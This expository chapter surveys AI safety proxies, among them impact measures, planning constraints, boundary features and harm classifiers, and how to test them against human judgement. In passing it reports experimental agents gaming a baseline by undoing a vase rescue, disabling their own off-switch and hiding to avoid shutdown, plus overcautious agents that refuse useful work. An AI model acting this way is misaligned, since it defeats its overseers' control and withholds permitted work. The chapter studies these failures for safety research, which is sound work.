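A designer can also impose several simple proxies at once. A harm then gets through only if no rule forbids it, so adding a rule can never increase missed harm. However, false alarms accumulate because the system must avoid anything that any rule forbids. If each of ten rules wrongly forbids 2 per cent of harmless answers, together they forbid between 2 and 20 per cent. Rules can also conflict, for example if a car would have to speed up for the driver behind and brake for the one in front. No action then satisfies every rule, and the designer has to decide which rule should give way.

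## Limiting change, or learning harm from human judgements

A hand-written rule requires someone to know in advance about a hazard such as an overdose, a collision or a pathogen. A household robot or a software agent can do damage in more ways than anyone could list. Some researchers therefore limit how much a system may change its environment, whatever the change is. Others train a network on cases that people have labelled so that it learns to recognise harm, or have a language model apply written principles.

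### Asimov's first law as a planning constraint

Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to express part of the law in a form that could be obeyed by planning software, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. In their example, a software agent is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents.

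They considered giving the agent a utility function, but it might then have to compare every possible plan to find the best one. They chose two simpler constraints on a condition *C*:

- **dont-disturb(*C*)**: if *C* is true at the start, it must still be true after every action in the plan.
- **restore(*C*)**: if *C* is true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the goal itself requires it to be false.

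To protect the documents, the author sets *C* to "the file is on tape or still on the disk", for every file. Before adding an action to its plan, the agent checks each of the action's effects against each constraint. If it finds a conflict, it has four options:

- **Disavow.** The effect was already true at the start, so the action changes nothing.
- **Confront.** The effect occurs only under some condition, and the agent plans to make that condition false.
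- **Evade.** The agent keeps *C* true in another way, here by copying the file to tape first.
- **Refuse.** The agent drops the action and looks for another.

Deleting a file always removes it, so the agent in the example can only evade or refuse. A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's orders, so the agent will refuse to delete the last copy of a paper. The user's orders override a restore constraint, so the agent will leave a file uncompressed if the order requires that.

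Unlike ordinary rules, dont-disturb constraints can't contradict one another, because a plan that changes nothing satisfies all of them. They also don't require the agent to fix problems that existed before it started.

Weld and Etzioni did not formalise the part of Asimov's law that forbids harm through inaction. They expected users to find an agent that protected them from themselves extremely annoying, and they feared that it might refuse useful work to keep looking for dangers. Their method also assumes that the agent knows the initial state completely and that nobody else changes anything. Someone still has to name every condition worth protecting, so an agent told only to protect files will not protect a vase.

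### Penalising lost options

An **impact measure** removes the need to name each condition. It scores how far an agent has changed the world, and the designer subtracts the score from the agent's reward for its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form

*r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s*′)

where *r* is the task reward, *s* is the current state, *s*′ is a baseline state to compare it with, *d* measures the deviation between the two, and *β* is the price of deviating. As with the harm-penalised utility, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. A robot should walk around a vase to avoid breaking it, but it has to break eggs to make an omelette.

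The simplest choice of *d* measures how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. It has the drawback that breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred, since neither can be undone. Krakovna and colleagues instead use **relative reachability**, which measures how many options the agent has lost:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max{0, *R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*)}

The sum runs over all states *x*, and |*S*| is the number of states. *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can reach *x* from *s* with certainty and 0 if it cannot reach *x* at all. The designer can also discount *R*(*s*; *x*) for the time the agent takes to reach *x*.

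Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this idea from reaching states to achieving goals. In **attainable utility preservation**, the designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it does not pursue. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward it could still collect for goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty is the total change in these amounts:

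penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The agent then maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

where *R* is its task reward and *λ* sets its caution. The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

The auxiliary goals need not refer to harm. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough in their small test worlds. They argue that an accident such as breaking an expensive machine interferes with many goals at once. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve arbitrary goals will therefore tend to preserve its ability to achieve the goal its designers should have given it.

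### A vase in the way

A grid of six squares is enough to work through the calculation. The robot has to get from the top left to the top right, and it breaks the vase if it enters the middle square of the top row.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Vase | Goal |
| Floor | Floor | Floor |

The direct route takes two moves, and the detour through the bottom row takes four. A state consists of the robot's position and the condition of the vase. The robot can stand in five squares while the vase is whole and in all six once it is broken, which makes 11 states. The robot can reach all 11 while the vase is whole, since it can still break the vase later, but only six once the vase is broken. If *d* ignores travel time, breaking the vase gives a deviation of 5/11, or about 0.45, and the detour gives none. If the robot loses one point per move and receives the penalty once, it prefers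 the detour when *β* is above 4.4.

Attainable utility preservation works similarly. Suppose the three auxiliary goals are to have a whole vase, to have a broken vase and to stand in the bottom left corner, and each counts as 1 if the robot can still achieve it. Breaking the vase makes the first goal unachievable, so the robot loses *λ*/3.

In this grid nothing moves except the robot, so it is obvious that the baseline should contain a whole vase. The choice is harder when other things are happening. Like the default in a formal definition of harm, the baseline can then decide the verdict. Researchers have used three:

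- **Starting state**: the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction**: the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- **Stepwise inaction**: the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Krakovna and colleagues use a simulated sushi restaurant to show a problem with measuring change against the starting state. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once he eats it, the agent can never return the world to its starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt, although it could have reached its own goal without interfering.

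The inaction baseline fails differently. In another test, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Every measure that penalised gains as well as losses led to this behaviour, and so did relative reachability when it took travel time into account. Stepwise inaction avoids the problem because it penalises the agent only once for each action, and undoing the rescue doesn't cancel that penalty.

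But stepwise inaction does not penalise damage that would also have followed from doing nothing at that moment. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driving system did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee inside would spill anyway, so the system gets no penalty for spilling it. The but-for test fails in the same way in cases of preemption.

The table applies the three baselines to a vase, using a measure that penalises any change.

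| Event | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot walks through the vase | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| The owner smashes the vase | Penalty | None | None |
| The robot saves the vase from a belt | Little or none | Penalty for as long as the vase is whole | One penalty, at the rescue |
| The robot smashes the vase just before a falling shelf would have | Penalty, but hardly more than for waiting | Almost none | Almost none |

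Stepwise inaction also needs a way to detect delayed effects. A vase that the robot has just put on the belt is still whole, so comparing states immediately after the action shows no damage. Both groups therefore simulate what would happen next if the agent did nothing further. Without this simulation, Turner and colleagues' agent disabled its own off-switch in one test.

The off-switch is also why they penalise gains. An agent that expects to be shut down can keep its abilities by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also makes it harder for the agent to bring about desirable changes.

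### Harm without change, and change without harm

An impact measure misses harm that causes no lasting change. If a robot causes someone an hour of severe pain and they recover completely, every state that was reachable before is reachable again, so a measure that ignores time gives no penalty. Impact measures can also wrongly penalise a vaccine that wipes out a disease, because that is a large and irreversible change. Too much caution can also stop the agent from working. When *λ* was above 1, Turner and colleagues' agent never reached its goal, because finishing the task would have left it unable to achieve any of the auxiliary goals.

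*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the penalty counts only the agent's own options. If a robot locks someone in a room and keeps the key, the person loses most of their options, but the robot loses almost none. A low penalty also doesn't mean that things are going well, since a robot that stands still while a house burns down counts as having no impact. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the baseline in this research is used to measure change, not to judge performance.

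### From grids to language-model agents

The 2018 and 2019 experiments used worlds of at most a few dozen squares. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues considered intractable for anything more complex. Later work still penalises departures from a baseline but changes what the penalty measures. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but aims to penalise only negative effects.

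Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. They replace the auxiliary goals with "overseers", which can be any functions that score a proposed action, including smaller language models. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for the action and their scores for a cautious baseline action, such as deferring to a human. After each action, the system adjusts its own caution:

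new *λ* = *λ* + *η*(ℓ − *α*)

Here ℓ is 1 if the action led to a violation and 0 if it did not, *α* is the highest acceptable rate of violations, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. With *α* at 5 per cent and *η* at 0.1, a violation raises *λ* by 0.095 and a clean action lowers it by 0.005, so one violation cancels the effect of 19 clean actions.

Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of violations will not exceed *α*, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof requires that a sufficiently cautious agent eventually stops causing violations, so the baseline action has to be safe. In tests on software repair and text-based games, the measured rates closely matched the targets. But the system can adjust *λ* only if something detects each violation, so somebody has to define ℓ, and the guarantee covers only the harms in that definition.

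*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measured how much a side-effect penalty reduces useful work. Language-model agents could do favours for one another, and some of the favours were traps that could harm an absent team. Penalising harmful favours reduced the share of trap favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, so part of the improvement came from helping less. Automatic feedback about downstream errors could help agents choose safer ways to grant a favour.

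This penalty applies only to harm, not to all change, so the experimenters had to decide what counted as harm. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most researchers working with language-model agents have looked for side effects during evaluation, not training. One such evaluation, *HarvestBench* (2026), tests whether an agent will spend extra fuel to avoid killing animals that its task never mentions.

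### A short list that might be enough

A system might be safe without limiting all change and without a definition of harm if it kept a few well-chosen conditions. Dalrymple (2022), in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, proposed this as the **deontic sufficiency hypothesis**. ("Deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions.) It is about features of a *trajectory*, which is one finite course of events in the world model. Each feature is 0 if nothing has gone wrong in that respect and negative otherwise. The hypothesis claims that there is a list of features that people can understand and that meets two conditions:

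- **Sufficiency.** If every feature is near 0, humanity is very probably safe from existential catastrophe, such as extinction.
- **Feasibility.** With technology that science can provide, people can very probably bring every feature to 0.

The first condition holds in only one direction, since a world in which some feature is negative may still be safe. The list therefore does not have to match anyone's concept of harm. A world in which every feature is 0 might also contain a great deal of ordinary harm, because the hypothesis concerns only existential catastrophe.

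Dalrymple's main candidates are features that measure respect for *boundaries*, the divisions between living things and their surroundings. A boundary can be formalised as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the influence between an inside and an outside. For a person, these variables would roughly describe their skin, senses and actions.

*Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality*, a post that collects Dalrymple's statements on the subject, includes his sketch of a "night watchman" AI. It would protect its citizens' boundaries and their basic access to natural resources, and do nothing else. The system's score would be that of its lowest-scoring citizen. If three citizens scored 0, 0 and −4, the system would score −4.

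The features stop at 0 because Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded scores from safety specifications. They want it to be possible to satisfy a specification completely, which removes the pressure to optimise further. For example, a system that must ensure that nobody violates anyone's boundaries this year gains nothing by doing more once it has done so. If its task were to make as many people as possible as safe as possible, each extra wall or camera could raise its score, and it would always have a reason to consider a more extreme plan.

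A limit helps only if the system can reach it. "Nobody ever gets a bruise" also has a best possible score of 0, but a system with that aim could never stop. Similarly, a system that maximises the chance of keeping every feature at 0 can always try to raise that chance from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent, so whoever writes the aim should state what probability is high enough.

The main argument for the hypothesis is that it leaves much less to specify. *Safety first* quotes Dalrymple's plan to specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, and to leave the rest of human values until people have more time. Respect for boundaries also seems to depend less on a particular idea of the good life than well-being does. The arguments against a complete definition of harm do not refute the hypothesis, because the list does not have to be a complete definition.

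However, nobody has yet shown that such a list exists. In the online discussion *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, one commenter doubts that any finite set of rules would be enough. A proof could show that every feature stays near 0 in the world model, but not that this makes people safe. The hypothesis is that it does, and that claim rests on human judgement.

Boundaries are also an imperfect guide to harm. As others explain Dalrymple's account, boundaries would cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside the boundary. They would probably miss the bromide case too. The man read the chatbot's answer by choice and seasoned his own food, so nothing crossed his boundary against his will. But a doctor who operates on an unconscious patient does cross a boundary without consent. An exception for emergencies would allow the operation, but someone would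 have to define an emergency. The boundaries of property and communities also depend on local law and custom.

Another dispute is over whether an AI should only respect boundaries or also prevent others from violating them. The post that collects Dalrymple's statements supports the general idea but opposes making an AI minimise violations. A system that only has to respect boundaries can comply by leaving people alone, whereas one that has to prevent violations by others has a reason to watch and restrain them. Dalrymple acknowledges that a world protected by a single night watchman would be lost if the watchman ever failed.

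### Networks that recognise harm

An author who cannot write down the right features can try to learn them from examples. People label many cases as harmful or harmless, and developers train a neural network to reproduce the labels. The network then works as a function *N* that takes a description of a case and returns a number between 0 and 1, usually higher for cases similar to those that people labelled harmful. The author chooses a threshold, say 0.5, and uses the network in a logical formula:

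□(*N*(*s*) < 0.5)

This is a Level 4 specification, which has formal logic at the top and a network in place of a human concept. The formula is exact because *N* is a mathematical function.

A proof of the formula shows that the network's output stays below 0.5 in every state the system can reach in the world model. It does not show that nobody gets hurt, because that also depends on whether *s* includes the relevant facts, whether *N* gives the right answer for cases unlike its training data, and whether the labels match people's considered judgement.

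Suppose that none of the labelled answers mentioned sodium bromide, and that *N* gives "season your food with sodium bromide" a score of 0.12. *N* gives "disinfect the sink with bleach" a score of 0.61, because many of the harmful examples mentioned bleach. A chatbot that provably satisfies the formula may then recommend the bromide but not the bleach.

The proof can even be trivial. A filter could calculate *N* for every answer and substitute a fixed refusal whenever the score was 0.5 or more. If the refusal scores below 0.5, so does every answer that leaves the filter. This holds whatever the network has learned, even if the developers trained it on random labels. A proof is much harder if *N* scores what happens to people afterwards, because the verifier then has to check the network's output for every outcome that the world model allows.

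*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applies a method from aircraft control to a language model's output. Engineers choose a set of failure states and work backwards to find every state that leads to one. Here the states are the language model's internal representations, and the failure set consists of representations of harmful responses, such as violent instructions. A monitor can then intervene before the language model finishes its response. The paper describes a harmful completion as "guaranteed" from some states, but this is relative to the chosen failure set, so the method would not catch a harmful response whose representation lay outside it.

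Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, cannot single out one reward function as the right one. Labels for harm can have the same problem. If every harmful answer in the training data names a well-known poison, the labels fit both "names a well-known poison" and "would poison someone who followed it". More labels of the same kind would not show which of the two the network had learned, and people cannot easily find out by inspecting the network.

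Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once. For example, an author could train ten networks and require all ten scores to be below 0.5. The trade-off is the same as with several hand-written rules, except that networks trained on the same labels may all miss the same cases. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest defining harm by how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. This definition is closer to the intent, but the world model would have to predict the group's verdict, which would probably require another learned network.

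Researchers can measure how often a network disagrees with people on new cases, but a system that optimises against the network may select the cases the network gets wrong.

### Principles for a language model to apply

Developers can also write principles in ordinary language for a language model to apply, which is a Level 2 specification. In Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, an AI system uses written principles to give feedback on answers. Overman and Bayati describe such principles as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement.

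Written principles can cover cases that nobody labelled. If a language model has learned that bromide is toxic, it can apply a principle against recommending poisons to the bromide answer without having seen an example. People can also read the principles and argue about them, which they cannot do with the numbers in a network. But the verdicts depend on how the model interprets words such as "poison", so the same text may produce different verdicts if the developer replaces the model. The principles and the model together are another function from cases to verdicts, and a proof shows only that this function returned "complies".

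A learned test for harm can be an absolute limit instead of a penalty. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal that capable systems learn to recognise plans that might violate negative human rights, which are rights against interference, such as the right not to be tortured. The system would refuse to carry out such plans, and no other goal could override the refusal. Dont-disturb constraints have the same priority. This prevents a large reward from outweighing a harm that the system recognises, but it doesn't protect against harms the system fails to recognise.

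### Choosing between the families

The table compares the proxies by their errors and by the source of their values.

| | Limits on change | A short list of features | Learned harm or written principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm it misses** | Pain that leaves no trace; damage that inaction would also have caused | Disease inside the body; bad advice that people choose to follow | Kinds of harm that are missing from the labels or that the language model misreads |
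| **What it forbids needlessly** | Large improvements | Helpful acts that cross a boundary, such as emergency surgery | Harmless cases that resemble harmful ones |
| **Who supplies the values** | Whoever chooses the baseline and the size of the penalty | The authors of the list | The people who label cases or write principles, and the developers of the network |

The choice of baseline brings values into an impact measure, even if the measure seems to need none. Turner and colleagues explain that each baseline rests on a different assumption about how the world already serves the right goal. Using the starting state assumes that people have already arranged the world as they want it. The inaction baseline assumes that processes under way at the start will bring about what people want, and stepwise inaction assumes that people and other processes will keep adjusting to what the agent does.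 All of these assumptions may be wrong in a house that is on fire.

A designer can combine limits on change with learning from human judgements. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state in relative reachability, possibly with weights learned from human feedback, because people care about some options more than others. A robot would then receive a larger penalty for injuring someone's hand than for breaking a vase. But the designers would need human judgements about which losses matter, and impact measures were meant to avoid that need.

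## Testing a proxy against human judgements of harm

Whoever writes a poison list or builds a harm classifier can often guess what kinds of harm it will miss. To measure how much it misses, someone has to collect cases, ask people which ones are harmful and compare their answers with the proxy's output.

### The procedure

1. **Fix whose judgement counts as the intent.** The tester names the judges before collecting any data. They might be doctors, the chatbot's users or a cross-section of the public. The tester also decides how to combine their answers.
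2. **Draw cases** at random from the use for which the developer wants a guarantee.
3. **Label the cases blind.** Judges receive the facts that a careful person would want, but not the proxy's verdict, since some of them would defer to it.
4. **Count missed harms and false alarms separately.** If 1 per cent of answers are harmful, a proxy that passes everything is right 99 per cent of the time.
5. **Search for cases that separate the proxy from the judges**, because a random sample will contain few of them.

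The choice of judges can reverse the result. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had a safety expert and a large crowd label the same 350 chatbot conversations. The expert disagreed with the crowd's majority vote on 34 per cent of them, with only the expert calling the conversation unsafe in 30 per cent and only the crowd doing so in 4 per cent. Those 30 per cent are harms the crowd missed if the expert's judgement is the standard, but false alarms by the expert if the crowd's is.

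Judges also need to understand the question in the same way. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), six annotators first labelled the same 30 prompts, which revealed ambiguous cases, and the researchers then settled the guidelines. A pilot like this removes misunderstandings, but it can hide real differences of opinion if the guidelines prescribe one side.

For the fourth step, suppose the poison list passes 98,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 answers and forbids 2,000. The tester can draw 3,000 passed answers and 500 forbidden ones, mix them and send them to the judges. If the judges call 400 of the 500 forbidden answers harmless, then about 80 per cent of all the forbidden answers are false alarms, which is about 1.6 per cent of the 100,000 answers.

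### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the judges find no harm in any of the 3,000 passed answers. The true rate of missed harm could still be above zero. If a share *q* of all passed answers is harmful, the probability that *n* random ones are all harmless is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *q* at which such a clean sample would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05  
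*n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is very close to −*q*, so

*q* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. For 3,000 answers, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. The bound rises if the judges do find some missed harm:

| Missed harms among 3,000 passed answers | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.35% |

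A rate of 0.1 per cent may be far too high, because a chatbot that gives ten million answers a day could give 10,000 harmful ones. To bring the bound down to one in a million, judges would have to find no harm in three million answers. The raters in DICES took a median of two minutes per conversation. At that speed, having five judges rate each answer would take 500 hours of work for 3,000 answers and 500,000 hours for three million, which is about 250 years of full-time work for one person.

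The bound is also a poor measure of how good the proxy is, because harm may be rare to begin with. If one answer in 2,000 is harmful, a proxy that forbids nothing still has a 22 per cent chance of producing a sample of 3,000 with no harmful answers. To measure what the proxy contributes, the tester needs cases that the judges have already called harmful. If the tester tries 300 such cases and the proxy forbids them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on the share of harmful cases it misses. However, if only one answer in 2,000 is harmful, judges would have to read about 600,000 random answers to find 300 harmful ones.

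Judges can overlook harm as well. Someone who knows no chemistry may see nothing wrong with seasoning food with sodium bromide. If judges notice only half of the harmful answers and find none in a sample of 3,000, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.2 per cent, not 0.1.

### Why the bound does not travel

The calculation assumes that every answer comes independently from one fixed distribution of cases, the **reference distribution**. The bound applies only to that distribution.

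Suppose a proxy misses harm in 5 per cent of answers about restrictive diets and in no other answers. If 1 per cent of the tested answers concern such diets, the overall rate is 0.05 per cent, and a sample of 3,000 has about a 22 per cent chance of containing no misses. If a slimming club then adopts the chatbot and 40 per cent of its answers concern such diets, the rate rises to 2 per cent, 20 times the bound of 0.1 per cent, although neither the proxy nor the chatbot has changed. The distribution of answers can also shift because a system optimises against the proxy, which may lead it towards the cases the proxy gets wrong.

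A tester can partly guard against a change of users by sampling each subject separately. If 3,000 sampled answers about diets were all clean, the 0.1 per cent bound would hold for diets however often people asked about them, as long as they asked the same kinds of question. But this multiplies the labelling, and the tester must know which subjects matter.

### Looking for the proxy's mistakes

Rare failures are easier to find with a targeted search. The conversations in DICES came from people instructed to provoke the chatbot into an undesirable answer. For *Paved with True Intents*, a group of models first scored each prompt, and annotators labelled only the prompts with an average probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65, where the models were least certain.

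For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built cases that differ mainly in how harmful they are. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from completely benign to plainly harmful, keeping the central meaning the same. An algorithm then picked 150 varied prompts, most of them borderline. Rewriting prompts this way can expose a proxy that responds to a prompt's subject instead of its danger. For example, a classifier that gives "bleach the sink" and "drink bleach" the same score has probably learned to recognise the word "bleach".

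Searching for failures does not measure the error rate in ordinary use. Finding 40 missed harms shows that the proxy has at least 40 gaps, but users might meet one of them every hour or never. A search that finds nothing doesn't give a numerical bound on the error rate either, because the tester didn't draw the cases at random. A test report therefore needs to present the results from the random sample and the search separately.

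### When judges disagree

Most labelling projects ask three to five people about each case, which is too few to tell whether disagreement comes from a divided population or a careless rater. Aroyo and colleagues asked 123 people in the United States to rate all 350 conversations in DICES. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's label for the conversation was "unsafe". About 60 per cent of the ratings were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure".

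*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design for images. The researchers recruited 637 people, divided almost evenly among 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and collected about 32 ratings for each of 1,000 prompt-image pairs. Raters scored harm on a five-point scale, once for themselves and once for others. Their reliability score was 0.24, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The score was low partly because the researchers prioritised images that had divided earlier raters.

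Demographic groups differed, but not by much. The probability that a random woman would rate harm to herself higher than a random man would rate harm to himself was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest difference between ethnic groups was between Black and white raters, at 0.57. In *PluriHarms*, where 100 people each rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100, personal traits alone explained about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, while features of the prompts explained 27 per cent.

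Individuals were more predictable than these figures suggest. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the average ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions of individuals' ratings of the other 50 were off by 25 points on average. When they gave it one person's own 100 ratings instead, the error in predicting that person's other ratings fell to 20 points. Some of the disagreement therefore reflects stable differences in how people judge harm rather than carelessness.

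The rest of the disagreement may be error. Two minutes for 16 questions is enough for a first impression, but intent means *considered* judgement. Two raters who disagree about the bromide answer might agree once a toxicologist explains what bromide does. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere differences of belief from mistakes and badly designed tasks takes more work. A tester could give judges the relevant facts, let them revise their answers and count only the disagreement that remains.

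### A ceiling on measured accuracy

Disagreement, which Young uses to argue that no specification can capture harm, does limit the accuracy that any proxy can show in a test. At best, the proxy sides with the majority in every case, as in this invented set:

| Share of cases | How judges divide | Two random judges agree | Best proxy agrees with a random judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95 to 5 | 90.5% | 95% |
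| 30% | 80 to 20 | 68% | 80% |
| 10% | 55 to 45 | 50.5% | 55% |
| **All cases** | | **80%** | **86.5%** |

If a developer reports 85 per cent agreement on these cases, their proxy is close to the highest score possible. The table also shows that a proxy can agree with people more often than they agree with one another just by siding with the majority, so a higher rate of agreement does not mean its judgement is better than theirs.

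Using a panel's majority vote as the correct label raises the limit on a proxy's measured accuracy but doesn't remove it. Suppose 60 per cent of the population would call an answer harmful. A random panel of five will vote "harmless" 32 per cent of the time, so a proxy that always matched the population's majority view would appear wrong in nearly a third of such cases. With about 100 judges, the figure falls to around 2 per cent.

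The ceiling applies to a proxy that uses only the text. GPT-4.1's predictions show that a proxy can do better if it also uses information about whose judgement it has to match, but a specification for the public has to apply to everyone.

### How well current classifiers match people

Researchers often report agreement as **Cohen's kappa**, which corrects for lucky matches:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

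*IndicSafe* (2026), a test of language-model safety in South Asian languages, compared an AI judge with human annotators on a 5 per cent sample. Agreement (kappa) was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for tricky or ambiguous prompts. Across languages, it ranged from 0.60 for Punjabi to 0.69 for Hindi. Kappa does not distinguish missed harms from false alarms, so a safety case would need separate counts of each.

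Li and colleagues found much weaker agreement on borderline prompts. WildGuard, a classifier that developers use to screen prompts, differed from people's ratings by 40 points out of 100 when it gave yes-or-no verdicts and by 36 when it gave probabilities. Random guesses differed by 39. The comparison puts WildGuard at a disadvantage, because a yes-or-no verdict counts as 0 or 100 and is always far from a rating of 50. It also does not show that the classifier fails on clear cases. But GPT-4.1, a general model with no special training for this task, differed by only 26 points without seeing any examples.

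Disagreement between two classifiers sets a minimum on their average error rate, even without human labels. If each case has one correct yes-or-no label and two classifiers disagree, one of them must be wrong. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to between 10 and 20 per cent of samples from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Each pair's average error rate must therefore be at least half its disagreement rate, or 5 to 10 per cent.

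The images in *Whose View of Safety?*, a deliberately difficult set, give a higher minimum error rate. Rastogi and colleagues compared two classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, with raters trained in safety policy. The classifiers and the trained raters all called 51 per cent of the images safe and 9 per cent unsafe, and they split on the other 40 per cent. At least one of the three was wrong about each of those images, so their average error rate was at least 13 per cent. Judged against the study's diverse raters, all three often missed harm in images that involved bias, but missed less in sexually explicit ones.

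Classifiers also differ in the kinds of harm they flag. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found a kappa of 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 for the pairs that included ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks and financial crime, and more about chemical weapons and explosives. If two classifiers each flag a quarter of all answers, a kappa of 0.47 means they disagree on about one answer in five, and those answers are a good place to look for mistakes.

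Agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *StereoTales* (2026), a study of stereotypes in the output of language models, 23 models agreed with one another about harmfulness more than people did. But individual models' ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.46 to 0.59, and averaging all 23 models raised the correlation to just 0.64. Adding more models to a panel won't reveal a mistake they all share.

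### Where verified software went wrong

Software engineers can measure the gap between specification and intent more directly, and they have found faults even in systems with machine-checked proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which coordinate work across many computers, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers.

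Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes a passage from Fonseca and colleagues' paper that locates the bugs where the verified parts met everything else. The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to its surroundings. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none.

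The proofs evidently worked. Jones (2017), replying in the same mailing-list discussion, objects that a fair comparison would set verified systems against systems that engineers had checked by other methods with the same resources. That objection concerns whether verification is a good use of resources, and it does not affect the finding about where the faults lay.

MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, warns that a specification may guarantee too little or too much. Its example is a guarantee that the system will carry out a request at most once. If the specification omits this guarantee, a system can pass verification even if it repeats a payment when the customer's computer resends the request.

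Written requirements do not always settle what people intended. *It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes a contradiction in the 1981 standard for TCP, a protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. A diagram in the standard showed a computer sending one kind of message at a certain point, while a worked example showed it sending two. Programmers followed the example, and the diagram was corrected in 1989, so in this instance a particular case was a better guide to the intent than the general rule.

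### Scoring a specification

Lahiri's two measures, whether a specification accepts right behaviour and whether it rejects wrong behaviour, turn into a practical test. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, applied such a test to specifications that language models had written for 762 small programs in the language Rust. (They use "sound" and "complete" the opposite way round from Lahiri.)

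The test cases for each program paired inputs with either their correct outputs or outputs altered to be wrong. A good specification accepts every correct pair and rejects every altered one. Other cases contained inputs that the program should never receive. A verifier and a trusted version of the program confirmed the labels of all 11,641 cases.

One program was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. The language model's specification required the result to be as short as the shortest list, but didn't require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would accept the answer [9].

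The verifier accepted 7,081 programs as satisfying the specifications that language models had written for them. Wang and colleagues then checked those specifications in three ways.

| Check | Specifications it flagged |
|---|---|
| Is the specification empty, because it excludes every input or allows every output? | 1.5% |
| Does it give the wrong verdict on any test case? | 23.6% |
| Does the verifier fail to prove that it matches a trusted specification? | 53.2% |

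Only 42.3 per cent of the specifications passed all three checks. The last check is the least conclusive, since a failed proof does not establish a real difference. About 24 per cent had a more definite fault, such as getting a test case wrong. The language models included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which newer models have surpassed, so these rates may no longer hold.

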